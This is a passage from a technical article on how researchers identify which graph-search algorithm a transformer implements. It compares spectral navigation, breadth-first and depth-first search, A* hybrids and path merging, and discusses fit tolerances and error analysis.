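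From this, Cohen and colleagues derived an algorithm called Spectral Line Navigation. At each step, it follows the edge at the current node that is closest to any edge at the target. In the second cell of the corridor, with the target at the far end, the edge back is 2 away from the target's edge and the edge forward is 1.71 away, so it moves forward. The algorithm keeps no frontier and never returns to a node it passed over.

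Distances between edges in the four-head model had a correlation of 0.92 with the spectral distances. The theory also predicted that the model would need more dimensions than the graph has edges, up to 45 here. Models with 64 dimensions learned the task and a model with 32 failed, though 32 were enough when the graphs had at most 25 edges. These results fit the spectral account, but other algorithms that keep a separate record of every edge might need a similar width. The evidence doesn't include tests of whether moving an edge's coordinates changes the path.

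The derived algorithm solved 99.32% of the test problems and the model 99.42%. This closeness is weak evidence that the model uses the algorithm, because breadth-first search would solve 100%, only 0.58 points more than the model. Comparing which problems each one fails is more informative. On about 500,000 test problems, the model fails roughly 2,900 times and the algorithm 3,400 times. If the failures were unrelated, both would fail on only about 20 of the same problems, so a much larger overlap would support the spectral account.

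The algorithm can also vary the number of eigenvectors it uses, which the model may not be able to do. One eigenvector was enough for about 80% of graphs, and Cohen and colleagues used more for the others. If they chose the number to suit each graph, the 99.32% score comes from using the best of a family of algorithms each time. The model struggled most with graphs that contain many paths only slightly longer than the shortest. Breadth-first search never confuses such paths with the shortest, so this difficulty does suggest that the model uses approximate distances.

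If we compared this model with only the usual candidates, it would probably look like greedy best-first search with an unusually good heuristic. That would describe how the model picks the next node but not where the heuristic's estimates come from.

### Hybrids and what training can produce

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* describes a procedure that would match different algorithms on different problems. It constructs transformers with k ≥ 3 layers that write out a depth-first search but check before each move whether the goal is near. If an unvisited child leads to the goal within a total of 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, the model moves to the first such child. Otherwise it takes an ordinary depth-first step. The check uses sets of reachable nodes that double in range with each additional layer, as in path merging.

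With six layers, L is 9. If the goal in a directed tree is at most nine steps below the start, the model goes straight to it, as A* would with a perfect heuristic. If the goal is deeper, the model enters dead ends, as depth-first search does, until it is within nine steps of the goal. Researchers would therefore identify the algorithm as A* if they tested only short problems and as depth-first search if they tested mostly long ones.

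The paper proves that suitable weights for this hybrid exist, but it doesn't prove that training finds them. Its proof about training covers a two-layer model that carries out plain depth-first search. The researchers fixed the first layer and some of the second, trained the rest on written search traces from relabelled copies of one small graph, and proved that the model then generalises to every directed graph with the same number of nodes. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that, on trees, a one-layer transformer that writes out its steps can learn to go from goal to root or from root to goal.

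A model trained on depth-first traces can be expected to produce depth-first search, so the proof is of little use in predicting which procedure emerges when the training data contain only answers. Brinkmann et al. and Saparov et al. each trained models on answers alone and found procedures that work on many parts of the graph in parallel.

### A pretrained model that matched neither candidate

*Position* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) proposes AlgEval, a framework for testing which algorithms language models use, and applies it to the pretrained model Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt describes rooms connected in a small tree, with the goal two steps from the lobby. The model has to say whether a given path is valid, with a single "yes" or "no".

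Eberle and colleagues compared the model with breadth-first and depth-first search by assuming that each of its 32 layers might carry out one search step. For each layer, they took the two rooms with the most similar activations as that step, then compared the resulting sequence with every order in which either algorithm could search the tree. They counted steps as matching if they came in the right order, even if other layers came between them. The average match was 0.18 for breadth-first search and 0.24 for depth-first search.

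Eberle and colleagues rejected both candidates, although depth-first search was the better of the two. They suggest that the model gradually shifts its attention towards the correct path instead of searching exhaustively. The last token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path in 14 layers, and more to the incorrect path in three. A model with 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

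Rejecting both algorithms is reasonable, but the low matches don't show that the model performs no search. The study used a single tree, and checking a given two-step path requires only looking up two links. The method for extracting steps may also be unable to detect a search. From layer 4 onward, the pattern of similarities between rooms changed little from layer to layer, so the most similar pair may often have stayed the same. Running the same extraction on a network built to perform breadth-first search would show whether 0.18 is low for this method. A network that merges paths would also fail the comparison, because it doesn't handle one link per layer.

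### Testing whether any candidate fits

Identification, as defined earlier, requires the winning candidate to fit within a tolerance as well as to beat its rivals. The researcher can set that tolerance from the probe's error rate on something known, such as the walls. For example, 100 mazes of 24 cells give 2,400 readings. If the error rate is 5%, the correct algorithm should mismatch about 120 of them, with a standard deviation of about 11 if errors are independent. A candidate with 200 mismatches is a poor explanation, even if every rival has 400. Resampling whole mazes, as before, allows for correlated errors.

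A free-form model helps to show whether the best reference algorithm's errors follow a pattern. It predicts the decoded state without following any search algorithm, using the network step and features of each node, such as its distances from the start and goal, its number of neighbours and its place in a dead end. The researcher trains it on half the mazes and tests it on the rest. If the best reference algorithm predicts 85% of readings and the free-form model predicts 94%, much of the misfit is systematic, either because the network does something that isn't among the candidates or because the probe has a consistent bias. If the free-form model does no better than the algorithm, the errors may still follow a pattern that its features don't capture.

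The researcher should also report the errors by type of node. In the table for the 24-cell maze, all seven of breadth-first search's errors are in dead ends. It wrongly includes the far ends of the T and A branches and leaves out the whole B branch. Seven errors placed at random would all miss the path only about 2% of the time. The unvisited branch ends near the start and the visited cells beyond the goal suggest a search that runs from both the start and the goal and stops in the middle. The researcher can add bidirectional search to the list and test it on new mazes.

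For graph problems, useful types of node include those with several incoming edges and those unrelated to the query. Separate results for each path length also matter, because a total over all paths would have hidden the change that Brinkmann and colleagues found on paths longer than five edges.

### Whether an endless list defeats identification

Some observations rule out whole classes of algorithms at once, so they can narrow down what a network is running even though nobody can test every possible algorithm. For example, a network that processes a dead end from the tip isn't running any search that starts outside the dead end and expands only nodes it has generated, including searches that nobody has thought of. Dechter and Pearl's theorem likewise excludes a whole class if the network skips a node that A* must expand.

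A good absolute fit also limits how an unlisted rival can differ, because the 2ε bound given earlier applies to any algorithm that fits, listed or not. The rival can still differ on other mazes or in parts of the state that the researcher didn't decode. For example, path merging and breadth-first search can have identical sets for the start, but only path merging keeps sets for all the other nodes. A researcher who has decoded only the start's set can therefore claim that it grows like the visited set of breadth-first search on the tested graphs, but needs to check for the other nodes' sets before claiming that the network runs breadth-first search and not path merging.
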